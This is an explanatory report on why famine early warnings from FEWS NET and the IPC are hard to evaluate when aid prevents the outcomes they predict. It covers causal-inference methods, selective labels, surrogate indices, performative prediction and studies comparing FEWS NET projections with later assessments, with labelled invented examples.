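# Evaluating decision models when the true outcome arrives late or never: evidence from famine early warning

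## Famine warnings and why their outcomes are hard to observe

Famine early warning is the practice of forecasting severe hunger months ahead, so that governments and aid agencies can act before people die. Two of the main international systems are the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) and the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). The United States government set up FEWS NET in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa. The IPC is a partnership of UN agencies, charities and regional bodies that grades food insecurity on a five-phase scale, and FEWS NET uses a compatible version of that scale. Both publish a current assessment of how severe food insecurity is in an area and a projection of how severe it is likely to be in the coming months.

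Famine warnings are hard to check against what happened, because people issue them to prevent the famines they predict. In September 2022, FEWS NET's *Somalia Food Security Alert* (2022) projected famine by the end of the year in Baidoa and Burhakaba, two districts in southern Somalia, unless urgent aid arrived. Surveys in July had already found that 24.9% of young children in the rural population were acutely malnourished, not far below the famine threshold of 30%. Aid agencies increased their deliveries, and no famine classification followed. The IPC's (2024) list of past famine classifications includes Somalia only for 2011.

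The warning could be counted as a false alarm, judging by the map, or as a success if the aid prevented the famine, which was the purpose of issuing it. The absence of a famine is consistent with both interpretations. To see why they are hard to tell apart, one has to know what the two systems publish.

### The scale and the famine thresholds

The IPC scale measures acute food insecurity, a lack of food severe enough to threaten lives or livelihoods. The cut-offs below come from the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), still the current edition.

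| Phase | Typical household | Children under five acutely malnourished | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Meets its food and other essential needs | under 5% | under 0.5 |
| 2 Stressed | Eats just enough, cannot afford some other essentials | 5–9.9% | under 0.5 |
| 3 Crisis | Has gaps in its food, or avoids them only by using up what it lives from | 10–14.9%, or above usual | 0.5–0.99 |
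| 4 Emergency | Has large gaps, or avoids them only by emergency measures such as selling its last assets | 15–29.9%, or far above usual | 1–1.99, or over twice the reference rate |
| 5 Catastrophe/Famine | Has an extreme lack of food even after trying everything | 30% or more | 2 or more |

Areas are assigned phases, as households are. An area's phase is the most severe one for which at least 20% of its people are in that phase or worse. For example, a district of 200,000 people might have 20% in Phase 3, 12% in Phase 4 and 3% in Phase 5. The map would show Phase 3, because 35% of people are in Phase 3 or worse but only 15% are in Phase 4 or worse. Yet the 6,000 people in Phase 5 have an extreme lack of food. An area's phase also changes when the share of people in a given phase or worse rises from 19% to 21%, even though conditions have barely changed.

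An area is in famine only if three conditions hold at once. At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food. At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, usually meaning that their weight for their height is more than two standard deviations below the median of a reference population. And at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease, which amounts to 1,800 deaths over three months in a population of 100,000. Analysts exclude deaths from violence and other trauma. If the overall death rate is below its threshold but the threshold is within the survey's margin of error, they may instead use the death rate of young children, which has a threshold of four per 10,000 per day.

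A full famine classification normally needs reliable evidence on all three conditions. If the evidence is weaker but still points to famine, the IPC uses the label "Famine Likely". The two labels differ in the quality of the evidence, not in how badly off people are.

### How FEWS NET builds a projection

FEWS NET analysts project a phase by constructing the scenario they judge most likely, rather than by running a single model that outputs one. They follow the eight steps in FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections*. They fix the area and the period, classify current conditions, and write down assumptions about what will happen next. Then they work out how those assumptions would affect poor households' income, and then their food. If the rains fail, for instance, farms hire fewer labourers, so poor families earn less just as a bad harvest pushes prices up. The analysts then classify the households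 and then the area. Finally, they list events that could change the outcome.

According to Agrilinks' *Climate Services for Famine Early Warning*, the analysts, who are mainly social scientists, draft rainfall assumptions from seasonal forecasts and satellite images, and a team of scientists reviews the drafts every month.

Hunger forecasts rely partly on assumptions about aid. For Burkina Faso in mid-2026, FEWS NET (2026) expected food aid to cover 50–75% of needs for at least a quarter of the population, filling part of the gap in what households ate. If donors send more or less than assumed, the forecast can be wrong even if the analysts understood the drought.

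The list of possible events in the final step can lead to a separate statement, "Risk of Famine". FEWS NET's *Risk of Famine Guidance* (2021) explains that analysts use it when a credible scenario, though not the most likely one, would end in famine. Famine should therefore usually not follow a "Risk of Famine" statement, so its absence is weaker evidence of an error than it would be after a projection of famine.

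FEWS NET publishes full outlooks in February, June and October, each covering the next eight months in two four-month periods. It publishes updates in April, August and December, and every month its analysts also estimate how many people will need food aid about seven months later (FEWS NET, 2026). Cuts to US aid funding interrupted the service in 2025, leaving a gap in the series. When the service resumed that May, FEWS NET's *Global Food Security Update* (2025) had no classifications below the national level.

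### How the IPC reaches a classification

The IPC collects no data of its own. In each country, a technical working group of officials, UN agencies and charities gathers existing evidence, such as household surveys, nutrition surveys, prices and rainfall. The government hosts the group where feasible. The group scores each piece of evidence for method and timeliness. A household survey from the current season with at least 25 sampling clusters gets the top score, and a visitor's impression of dry fields from two months ago scores below the minimum. The group then compares the evidence with the cut-offs and debates until it agrees on a phase. IPC programme manager Jose Lopez told Devex in *Are slow famine declarations costing lives* that a classification can involve up to 100 analysts and many rounds of debate, a design meant to keep politics out.

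Each analysis usually takes one to three months. In *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (2026), Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues compare the two systems in Somalia. They counted three or four FEWS NET reports a year and two or three from the IPC, whose projections reach up to six months ahead and follow the local seasons. They also stress that FEWS NET's own analysts make its decisions, without the formal consensus among partners that the IPC requires.

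The Famine Review Committee must also examine any classification of Famine or Famine Likely, current or projected, before it is published, including those in FEWS NET's products. The committee consists of four to six independent experts in food security and nutrition, who can confirm or reject the classification. The review typically takes two to three weeks, according to FEWS NET (2024), and the working group can then adjust its analysis. The committee reviews evidence that others have collected, so it cannot fill the gap when no survey was carried out.

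### Four obstacles to checking a warning

The outcome of a famine warning arrives late, and sometimes never. As hunger worsens, people first eat less and fall ill, then acute malnutrition rises, and deaths come last. Surveys usually ask households about deaths over roughly the past 90 days, so even a new death rate describes the previous three months. The total toll takes far longer to establish, if anyone establishes it at all. In a list of crises that went to the Famine Review Committee, the World Peace Foundation (2024) gives death estimates that span several years for some and "Not known" for others, including Madagascar, Gaza and Darfur. The 2026 edition of an annual global survey of food crises also had the fewest countries with usable data in a decade, and UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) attributes the apparent fall in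 hunger largely to that shortage.

Aid hides the outcome in a different way, by putting another in its place. A current assessment describes conditions with the effects of aid included. FEWS NET's *Mozambique Food Security Outlook Update* (2022) classified parts of Cabo Delgado, in northern Mozambique, as "Stressed!" (Phase 2) in April 2022. The exclamation mark means that the area would be in a worse phase without food aid, but an evaluator who scores forecasts against the map will still record Phase 2. The outcome without aid is *censored*, the statistical term for an outcome hidden from the evaluator. Projections do allow for aid, but the IPC tells its analysts to include only aid that is already planned and likely to be funded and delivered, and to leave out newly requested aid. By design, the forecast therefore omits aid that donors send because of the warning. Aid also tends to go where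 the warnings are gravest, so the hidden outcomes are not a random sample.

Better records would shorten the delay and show exactly where aid went and how much of it arrived. They would still not show what would have happened if nobody had acted on the warning. That outcome is *counterfactual*, meaning it did not take place, so somebody has to estimate it. FEWS NET's *Food Assistance Outlook Brief* (2024) includes such an estimate in its count of people in need, which adds those who would probably be in Phase 3 or worse without aid. The estimate depends on analysts' judgment of how much difference the aid makes. The IPC's manual has no method for making one, though the partnership calls the analysis important and says it will look into it.

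Weather can also leave a warning untested. The IPC had warned that displaced people around Baidoa were at risk of famine in late 2026 if severe floods came. In November the IPC's *SOMALIA* update withdrew that warning because the floods had not come. We therefore don't know whether the floods would have led to famine.

Food insecurity would still be hard to observe even if nobody sent aid, because it is *latent*, meaning that no instrument measures it directly and analysts infer it from signs that often conflict. In Tete, Mozambique, in 2016, 44% of households had a "poor" score on a standard food consumption survey, which by the cut-offs indicates Phase 4 or worse. The working group chose Phase 3. It noted that 13% of households there scored as poor even in a normal year, and that fewer than 10% were now resorting to emergency measures. The group may well have been right, but there is no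 more accurate measurement to check its classification against.

Experts assessing the same place can also disagree. In late 2020 the working group for South Sudan put Pibor County in Phase 4. The IPC's *South Sudan Famine Review* (2020) reports that the Famine Review Committee classified four of the county's subdistricts as Famine Likely and left four others unclassified for lack of essential evidence. The number of people counted in each phase can also depend on the classification system. When Uganda's figures switched from FEWS NET's classification to the IPC's, the change of method alone added 3.3 million people to the Phase 3 count, according to *New Global Report on Food Crises, 2026* (2026). An evaluator who compares a projection with a later assessment is therefore comparing two judgments, sometimes made by the same organisation.

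The same four problems arise when a person or institution makes rare, grave decisions using forecasts or recommendations from an AI system, here called an AI advisor. If the advisor recommends that a government evacuate a city or a regulator rescue a bank, the full result may take years to appear, the action can prevent the predicted disaster so that it never enters the record, nobody can observe what would have happened without the action, and there may be no agreed way to measure the harm.

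### Precision, recall and the persistence baseline

Evaluators have mostly set these difficulties aside and counted how often projections match later assessments. They commonly use three measures. *Precision* is the share of warnings that were followed by a crisis. *Recall* is the share of crises that were preceded by a warning. *Accuracy* is the share of all forecasts that were correct, including forecasts of no crisis. None of these means much without another forecast's score for comparison. The simplest serious comparison is the *persistence baseline*, which forecasts that the next period will be like the last.

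The numbers below are invented. They cover 100 districts over one season. A district is in crisis if the later assessment put it in Phase 3 or worse. Ten districts end up in crisis. Ten were in crisis the season before, and seven were in crisis both seasons.

| Forecaster | Warned, crisis | Warned, no crisis | No warning, crisis | No warning, no crisis | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
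| Analysts | 8 | 4 | 2 | 86 | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| Persistence | 7 | 3 | 3 | 87 | 70% | 70% | 94% |
| Never warn | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 | none | 0% | 90% |

Someone who never warns of a crisis scores 90% on accuracy because most districts are not in crisis. The effect is extreme for famine, where a forecaster who always ruled it out would be useless but almost never wrong. The IPC's list of famines to October 2024 has only four entries, for Somalia, Sudan and South Sudan (twice), and PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026) adds parts of Gaza and Sudan in 2025.

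Persistence is harder to dismiss because it ties with the analysts on accuracy and beats them slightly on precision. But it can predict a crisis only where one has already begun, so it misses all three new crises, the kind early warning is meant to catch. The analysts missed two crises in all, so they caught at least one of the new ones.

Suppose that aid reached the four districts where the analysts warned and no crisis came. If all four would have been in crisis without it, the analysts' precision measured against the no-action outcome is 100% (12 of 12 warnings) and their recall is 86% (12 of 14 crises). If the four would have been fine anyway, precision stays at 67%, but the counts in the table are the same in both cases.

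## What can be inferred when a warning changes the outcome

Statisticians deal with hidden outcomes by defining two *potential outcomes* for every case, only one of which happens. For a district in a given season, Y(0) is the outcome if nobody acts on a warning, and Y(1) is the outcome if somebody does. Each is 1 for a crisis and 0 for no crisis. Projections already allow for planned aid, so "nobody acts" here means that nobody sends more aid than was planned.

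A famine warning is a forecast of Y(0), the outcome without extra aid, but evaluators score it against whichever outcome occurred. The score is fair if the district got no extra aid. If aid did arrive, evaluators are scoring the warning against Y(1), the outcome with aid, which the forecaster was not trying to predict. Because aid tends to follow warnings, this mismatch affects mostly warnings rather than forecasts of no crisis.

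### Two worlds with the same record

In a hypothetical season, a forecaster warns of a crisis in 50 of 200 districts, and all 50, and no others, get extra aid.

In World A, the forecaster is good and the aid works. Fifty districts would reach crisis without aid. The forecaster warns of 40 of these crises and misses 10. It also warns in 10 districts that would not have reached crisis even without aid. Aid then prevents 30 of the 40 crises that were correctly forecast.

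In World B the forecaster is poor and the aid does nothing. Only 20 districts would reach crisis. The forecaster warns of 10, misses the other 10 and raises 40 false alarms.

| Districts | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Warned, crisis despite aid | 10 | 10 |
| Warned, no crisis because aid prevented it | 30 | 0 |
| Warned, no crisis and none was coming | 10 | 40 |
| Not warned, crisis | 10 | 10 |
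| Not warned, no crisis | 140 | 140 |
| Precision and recall on the outcomes that occurred | 20%, 50% | 20%, 50% |
| Precision and recall on the no-action outcomes | 80%, 80% | 20%, 50% |

An evaluator cannot distinguish the second row from the third because both produce 10 warnings followed by a crisis, 40 followed by none, 10 missed crises and 140 quiet districts. These four counts are the same whether the forecaster's warnings were right four times in five or one time in five.

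If we assume that aid never causes a crisis, we can still put limits on precision and recall. The 10 warned districts that had a crisis despite aid would also have had one without it, so at least 10 of the 50 warnings were right. Any of the other 40 may have been right too. True precision is therefore between 20% and 100%, and true recall is between 50% (10 of 20 crises) and 83% (50 of 60).

These bounds are wide, but they rule out pure guessing. Someone who picked 50 districts at random would expect about the same crisis rate among them as among the rest, which is 10 in 150, or 7%. The rate among the warned districts was at least 20%. However, naming the districts that were in crisis last year might do as well as the warnings. Without the assumption, the lower bound no longer holds. Cheap food aid could ruin local farmers, for example, and cause a crisis that would not otherwise have happened,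 so precision could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Data from more districts with this pattern of warnings and aid would leave the same range of possible values. Statisticians would say that these data do not *identify* the quantity, because even an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would not determine its value.

### Learning from warned districts that got no aid

We could tell the two worlds apart if aid missed some of the warned districts by accident. Suppose a shipping delay kept it from 10 of the 50. About 8 of those 10 would have a crisis in World A and about 2 in World B, so even this small group would probably be enough to show which world we are in. Randomized trials of aid create such gaps deliberately. In ordinary operations, agencies don't choose at random, and the districts they leave out are usually milder cases than the rest.

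Evaluators can correct for this bias if they know why agencies aided some districts and not others. Suppose that in World A, 30 of the 50 warned districts have a failed harvest and 20 have a poor one. Without aid, all of the first group and half of the second would reach crisis, so the true precision is 80%. Agencies aid 27 of the failed-harvest districts and 10 of the poor-harvest districts. Of the 13 districts left without aid, 8 have a crisis, so precision calculated from those districts alone would be 62%. Evaluators can instead weight each unaided district to represent all the warned districts with the same kind of harvest. One in ten failed-harvest districts went without aid, so each of those counts ten times, and each unaided poor-harvest district counts twice because half went without aid. The weighted total is 30 + 10 = 40 crises in 50 districts, or 80%. This method is called *inverse-probability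 weighting* because each weight is one divided by the probability of going without aid.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, worked out a version for patients whose treatment can start at any time. They drop each patient's record from the moment the treatment departs from the strategy under test, and reweight the patients who remain. They also show that simply scoring the untreated patients, without weights, gives biased results. Their method needs four assumptions:

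- The evaluator has recorded everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.
- The outcome seen in an untreated case is that case's Y(0).
- Every kind of case had some chance of going untreated. This is *positivity*.
- The model behind the weights is correct.

*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) points out that one can measure how well a model, such as a forecaster's, predicts an outcome under a given treatment even if the model has the wrong form.

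In famine relief, positivity is the assumption most likely to fail. If agencies had reached all 30 districts with failed harvests, there would have been no similar unaided district to compare them with, and the weight would have been one divided by zero. The worst-hit districts that receive no aid are often cut off by fighting. Fighting also causes hunger, so an evaluator has to record it and adjust for it too.

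*Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) examines when a prediction can be used in place of the missing outcome, with radiotherapy as its example. A model developed on earlier data predicts how patients who received proton therapy would have fared with photon therapy, and the average difference between predicted and observed outcomes is the estimated effect of protons. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the predictions for those patients. A famine forecaster who credited aid with every predicted crisis that failed to appear would count 40 crises prevented in either world, but the correct number is 30 in World A and none in World B. The reasoning would also be circular, because it assumes that the forecasts are accurate, which is what the evaluator set out to check.

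### Selective labels

Courts have a similar problem with bail. A judge can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing the defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is a recorded outcome, and here earlier human decisions determine which cases have one. Verification bias is an older example from medicine, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If only patients who look ill get the definitive test, a study confined to them will give a biased estimate of a cheaper test's accuracy.

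D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem as a consultant to a small-loans company. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer had granted a loan that a model would have refused, but there were no such records when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have granted. Sending aid to a district likewise prevents anyone from observing what would have happened without it.

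Researchers have found several ways to estimate what would have happened under a different decision, but each needs some feature of the setting that famine may lack. Courts, for example, often assign cases to judges roughly at random. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would have jailed, so their records give partial evidence of how people jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) sets out what can and cannot be learned from such differences. Donors also differ in generosity, but nobody assigns districts to them at random.

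Comparing districts on either side of a threshold is more promising. Districts just below and just above the IPC's 20% threshold for a phase are nearly alike but may get very different amounts of aid. If crises were much rarer just above the threshold than just below it, aid would be the likely reason. This natural experiment is valid only if aid is the only thing that changes at the threshold and analysts don't nudge districts across it. Nudging is a real worry when a working group debates the phase and everyone knows how it will affect funding. The comparison also measures the effect of aid only in districts close to the threshold, which are rarely the ones on the edge of famine.

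In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomise the advice rather than the decisions. They count an error whenever a decision does not fit Y(0), which happens when either a released defendant misses court or a detained defendant would have come back. Nobody can count errors of the second kind, but one can still tell whether advice reduces the total number of errors.

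Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without advice and 1,000 with it, assigned at random. Without advice, they release 700 people, of whom 100 fail to return. With advice, they release 720, of whom 105 fail to return. The advised judges wrongly release 5 more people and rightly release 15 more (615 against 600). Because the cases were assigned at random, each group contains about the same number of people who would return if released, so the advised judges must have wrongly detained about 15 fewer. Advice has cut errors by about 10 per 1,000, although the total number of people wrongly detained remains unknown in both groups.

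Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found that a standard risk score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the score alone would have produced more errors, largely because it recommended cash bail too often.

The method requires that advice affect the outcome only through the decision. In a court case, for example, the defendant must not know whether the judge saw the advice. A published famine warning breaks this condition if grain traders read it and start hoarding. A private recommendation from an AI advisor to an official might satisfy it, but the method would also need enough similar decisions to randomise which ones receive a recommendation.

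A forecasting model that has never been used to direct aid can also be compared, within bounds, with the analysts who do direct it. Suppose a new model agrees with the analysts about every aided district except four, where it would have given no warning. Wherever they agreed, they were right or wrong together, so those districts don't affect the comparison. Where the analysts gave no warning and no extra aid went, the outcome shows who was right. The only uncertainty is in the four districts, where the model made four more errors than the analysts if all four would have had a crisis without aid, and four fewer if none would have. The more the two forecasters agree about where to send aid, the more closely an agency can compare them, even when nobody knows the precision of either. This is much more useful than the bounds on precision in the 200-district example, because an agency choosing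 between forecasters only needs to know which is better.

### Substitutes for outcomes that arrive late

When an outcome is late, evaluators can use an early stand-in, or *surrogate*, as cancer trials often use tumour size in place of survival. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine many early outcomes into one surrogate. They use an older dataset to learn how the early outcomes predict the late one, then apply that relationship to a new experiment where only the early outcomes are known. In a job-training experiment in California, employment over the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data.

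Applied to famine, the method would use malnutrition and food consumption a few months after aid arrived to estimate deaths. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. First, nothing unrecorded may influence both who gets the treatment and how they fare, which a randomised experiment ensures. Second, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early ones. This would fail if aid convoys also carried measles vaccine, which can save a child without changing the child's weight. Third, the link between early and late outcomes must be the same as in the older data, and a cholera outbreak could change it.

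A surrogate can improve while the true outcome gets worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a website change that makes loyal users more active but puts off a smaller number who were already likely to leave. Average activity rises, and so do departures. Aid could similarly raise average nutrition but increase deaths if it improved nutrition in towns along the main road while drawing supplies away from remote villages where children were close to death.

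Companies can check their surrogates against the outcomes of past experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) did this with experiments at Netflix and concluded that running more and shorter tests was worth the loss in reliability. No comparable set of famine trials with complete death counts exists. Even if one did, malnutrition measured after aid arrives is a surrogate for deaths with aid, so it provides an earlier estimate of Y(1) but does not reveal Y(0), the deaths that would have occurred without aid.

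### Forecasts that change what they predict

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can still be accurate after it changes the outcome. Let R(p) be the probability of an event once somebody has published a forecast of p. The forecast is accurate if R(p) = p. At least one such forecast always exists if R has no jumps, because an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal.

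But a forecast that comes true can be less useful than one that doesn't. Suppose the chance of famine in a district is 80% if forecasters publish zero, and every 10 points on the published forecast draws enough aid to reduce that chance by 6 points. Then R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, and the only forecast that comes true is 50%. A forecaster who publishes 80%, the right figure for Y(0), will see famine in 32% of such cases and look alarmist. If another publishes 50%, famine will follow in half of the cases and that forecaster will look perfectly *calibrated*, which means that events forecast at 50% happen 50% of the time. An evaluator who scored both on what happened would prefer the second forecaster, even though publishing 50% led to more famines.

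When a forecast affects how much aid is sent, it may be that no forecast can match the resulting chance of famine. Suppose aid depends on a trigger, a threshold fixed in advance, and is sent in full only if the forecast chance of famine is above 50%. Suppose also that this aid cuts the chance of famine from 80% to 20%. Any forecast of 50% or less is then too low, because no aid is sent and the chance stays at 80%, while any higher forecast is too high, because aid reduces the chance to 20%.

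Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea to machine learning as *performative prediction*. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed source, but in their framework the data D(θ) depend on the settings θ of the model in use. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model fits the data it produces any better. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data it produces. The two can differ, because a stable model's own data can't show what would have happened with another model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers.

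The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model on recent records. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In the 80% district, a forecaster who began at 80% and each year published the latest famine rate would next publish 32%, then 61% and 44%, eventually settling at 50%. A model retrained on recent maps therefore forecasts the outcome after aid, which is the wrong quantity for deciding where to send aid.

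*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it brings about and still have the largest error of any predictor under consideration. According to *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), retraining only on recorded cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the stable one when the model's decisions also determine which outcomes are recorded.

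### Models that do harm and still look accurate

Famine warnings tend to be self-defeating, but some other forecasts are self-fulfilling, and those can hide real damage. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped, and they die sooner, as the model predicted.

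A hypothetical example shows how a harmful policy can improve a model's measured performance. In this example, everyone used to get radiotherapy, and 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones survived six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours and raises survival by 20 percentage points for fast ones. Under the new policy, survival stays at 60% for slow tumours and falls to 20% for fast ones. The AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random survivor than to a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. If the two groups are equally large, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so the hospital's monitoring report shows an improved model even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumours die within six months.

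Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that whether a change in AUC indicates benefit or harm depends on who was treated before the model was used. If nobody was treated before and the model directs treatment to high-risk cases, a fall in AUC means that treatment helped, because it saved people the model had flagged. The same fall means that the model did harm if everybody was treated before. They also proved that a model that is calibrated both before and after people start acting on it has had no effect on outcomes, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect.

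For famine, this implies that if a warning system's figures matched events equally well before and after donors began to rely on it, its warnings had saved nobody, even though stable accuracy usually counts in a system's favour. However, the proofs cover a simple setting, with two types of patient and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. Famine aid has always gone to some districts and not to others, so a fall in a forecaster's AUC is not enough to show that aid is working. Forecasters also get worse for ordinary reasons, such as losing their data.

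### Counting the outcomes a warning could prevent

Testing a warning system on data from before anyone acted on its warnings avoids these feedbacks, because every recorded outcome was Y(0). Precision and recall then measure how well the system predicts Y(0), but they still do not measure the benefit of acting on its warnings. In a paper whose title begins *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) ask what such tests reveal about alerts that trigger a medical intervention.

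Their answer is that the tests give a ceiling. An alert can prevent an outcome only if the outcome was coming and the alert came before it, so the number of correct alerts is the most that the system could prevent. To get from the ceiling to an estimate one needs the *risk ratio* ρ, the risk with the intervention divided by the risk without it. If ρ is the same for everyone, the expected number of outcomes is

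outcomes with alerts = outcomes without alerts − (1 − ρ) × correct alerts.

In World A, 10 of the 40 crises still occur after aid, so ρ is 0.25. The formula gives 50 − 0.75 × 40 = 20 crises, which matches the table. In World B, ρ is 1, so correct warnings prevent no crises. If ρ is constant, we can rank two systems without knowing its value, because the one with more correct alerts prevents more crises.

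ρ is seldom constant. Some patients are too ill for the intervention to help. A model that finds these patients will have the same recall as one that finds an equal number of treatable patients, but it will do far less good.

Schuler and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated patients, represented by points drifting along a line. A point that crossed a certain mark counted as a bad outcome, and an alert gave the point a push back. When alerts went out at a predicted risk of 20%, 77% of them were correct in a test on past data, and they prevented 606 bad outcomes in a simulated trial. At a threshold of 40%, the alerts were slightly more precise, at 80%, but prevented only 74 bad outcomes, probably because they came later, when many of the points were moving too fast for the push to stop them. A famine forecaster who waits for firmer evidence likewise gains precision but leaves less time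 to deliver food.

### When a low-precision warning is worth acting on

How sure one should be before acting depends on what the action costs and what it saves. Let C be the cost of acting and L the *avoidable loss*, the part of the damage that acting would prevent if the crisis were coming. If the probability of a crisis without action is p, then acting saves pL on average and costs C. It is worth doing when pL > C, or

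p > C / L.

Under the *cost-loss rule*, an agency should send aid whenever the chance of a crisis is greater than the cost of the aid divided by the harm it would avert in a crisis. If aid to a district costs $10 million and would avert $100 million of harm, the agency should send it whenever the chance is above 10%. Most of the districts that receive aid may then turn out not to have needed it.

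Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 10 districts an 80% chance of crisis, 40 districts a 20% chance and 150 districts a 2% chance, with the costs just given.

| Policy | Districts aided | Expected precision | Cost | Harm averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid only the 80% group | 10 | 80% | $100m | $800m | $700m |
| Aid the 80% and 20% groups | 50 | 32% | $500m | $1,600m | $1,100m |
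| Aid every district | 200 | 9.5% | $2,000m | $1,900m | −$100m |

The best policy has a precision of 32%. An agency that judged its forecaster by precision would switch to the policy with 80% precision and give up $400 million of benefit.

When responses are disruptive and failures are rare, however, even a few false alarms can make an alarm worse than none. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied alarms that predict when a robot arm is about to fail at a task. It used a simulator to restore the same moment repeatedly and try different responses, which showed what happened both with and without an intervention. The robots usually succeeded, and a false alarm meant resetting the robot and starting again. Even if a detector spotted every failure immediately, having no alarm would be better once false alarms occurred on more than 2.0–3.3% of the successful runs. The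 real alarms passed conventional tests of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on them was no better than never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons that tested this.

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) argues that warnings of climate tipping points should also be judged by costs and benefits, and points out some complications. If acting cost nothing, one should act anyway, and the warning would be unnecessary. False alarms can damage a warning system's credibility as well as waste money, which raises C. Costs and benefits often fall on different people, so a donor and a farmer may reasonably want different thresholds for the same forecast.

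The rule also depends on the two quantities that aid makes hard to observe. The probability p refers to the outcome without action, and L depends on how much of the harm aid would prevent. If aid costs $10 million per district and each crisis causes $100 million of harm, aiding the 50 warned districts costs $500 million in either world, but it averts $3 billion of harm in World A and none in World B.

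## Comparing famine projections with later assessments

Evaluators usually test a famine forecaster by comparing the phase it projected for an area with the phase in its next current assessment of that area, and counting how often the two match. The test needs only published maps, which FEWS NET has put online back to 2009, so it is easy to run across many countries and years. But it scores projections against the outcome after aid, so evaluators could not use it to tell World A from World B.

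Five studies published since 2019 have run this test on FEWS NET. The overall scores range from 62% to 84%, partly because the studies cover different places and partly because they compare different things.

### Units, pairing and lead time

FEWS NET classifies livelihood zones, areas where people get their food and income in similar ways, and divides them along administrative boundaries. Because the zones differ greatly in size and sometimes change shape, Backer and Billing (2021) scored projections on a fixed grid in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*. Their data article, *Visualizing trends in food security across Africa, 2009–2020* (2021), describes cells of half a degree, about 55 km on each side near the equator.

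Bertetti, Agnolucci and colleagues (2024), in *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network*, object to counting by cell because a large zone fills many cells and so counts many times. They counted each combination of district and livelihood zone once, whatever its size or population. Seyffer and colleagues, who studied Somalia, instead gave each district the phase that covered most of its land.

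These choices can change the score a great deal. Suppose a region has one herding zone that fills 40 grid cells and 10 farming districts that fill one cell each. The forecaster is right for the herding zone and five of the farming districts. The score is 90% if each grid cell counts equally (45 of 50) but 55% if each zone or district counts equally (6 of 11). If 100,000 people live in the herding zone and 200,000 in each farming district, the forecaster is right for 52% of the population. Bertetti and colleagues suggest that future evaluations count households, which would be closer to what an aid agency needs to know.

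Evaluators must also decide which assessment to compare with which projection. FEWS NET's February outlook contains a near-term projection for February to May and a medium-term projection for June to September, and the next full assessment comes in June. Bertetti and colleagues compare the near-term projection with the June assessment, although the projection ran only to May. Backer and Billing and Seyffer and colleagues instead compare the medium-term projection with the June assessment, but June is only the first of the four months it covers. All three studies therefore measure how accurate FEWS NET's projections are about four months ahead, and none tests the later months of the eight-month outlook.

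FEWS NET made four assessments a year until 2015 and has made three a year since, according to *Predicting food crises using news streams*. So for more than half of the period that Backer and Billing studied, the next assessment came after three months instead of four. Less can change in three months, so this may have raised their score.

The IPC is harder to test because its current assessments rarely fall inside a projection period. Seyffer and colleagues compared each IPC projection with the assessment for the month after it ended, so a projection that was right in May could be marked wrong because conditions changed in June. They found 12 usable pairs of periods for the IPC and 24 for FEWS NET. They also lacked the IPC maps they needed for June 2021 to July 2022, during a severe drought. The IPC scored 64.5% and FEWS NET 61.8%, but the pairings differ so much that a gap of under three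 points is no reason to prefer either system.

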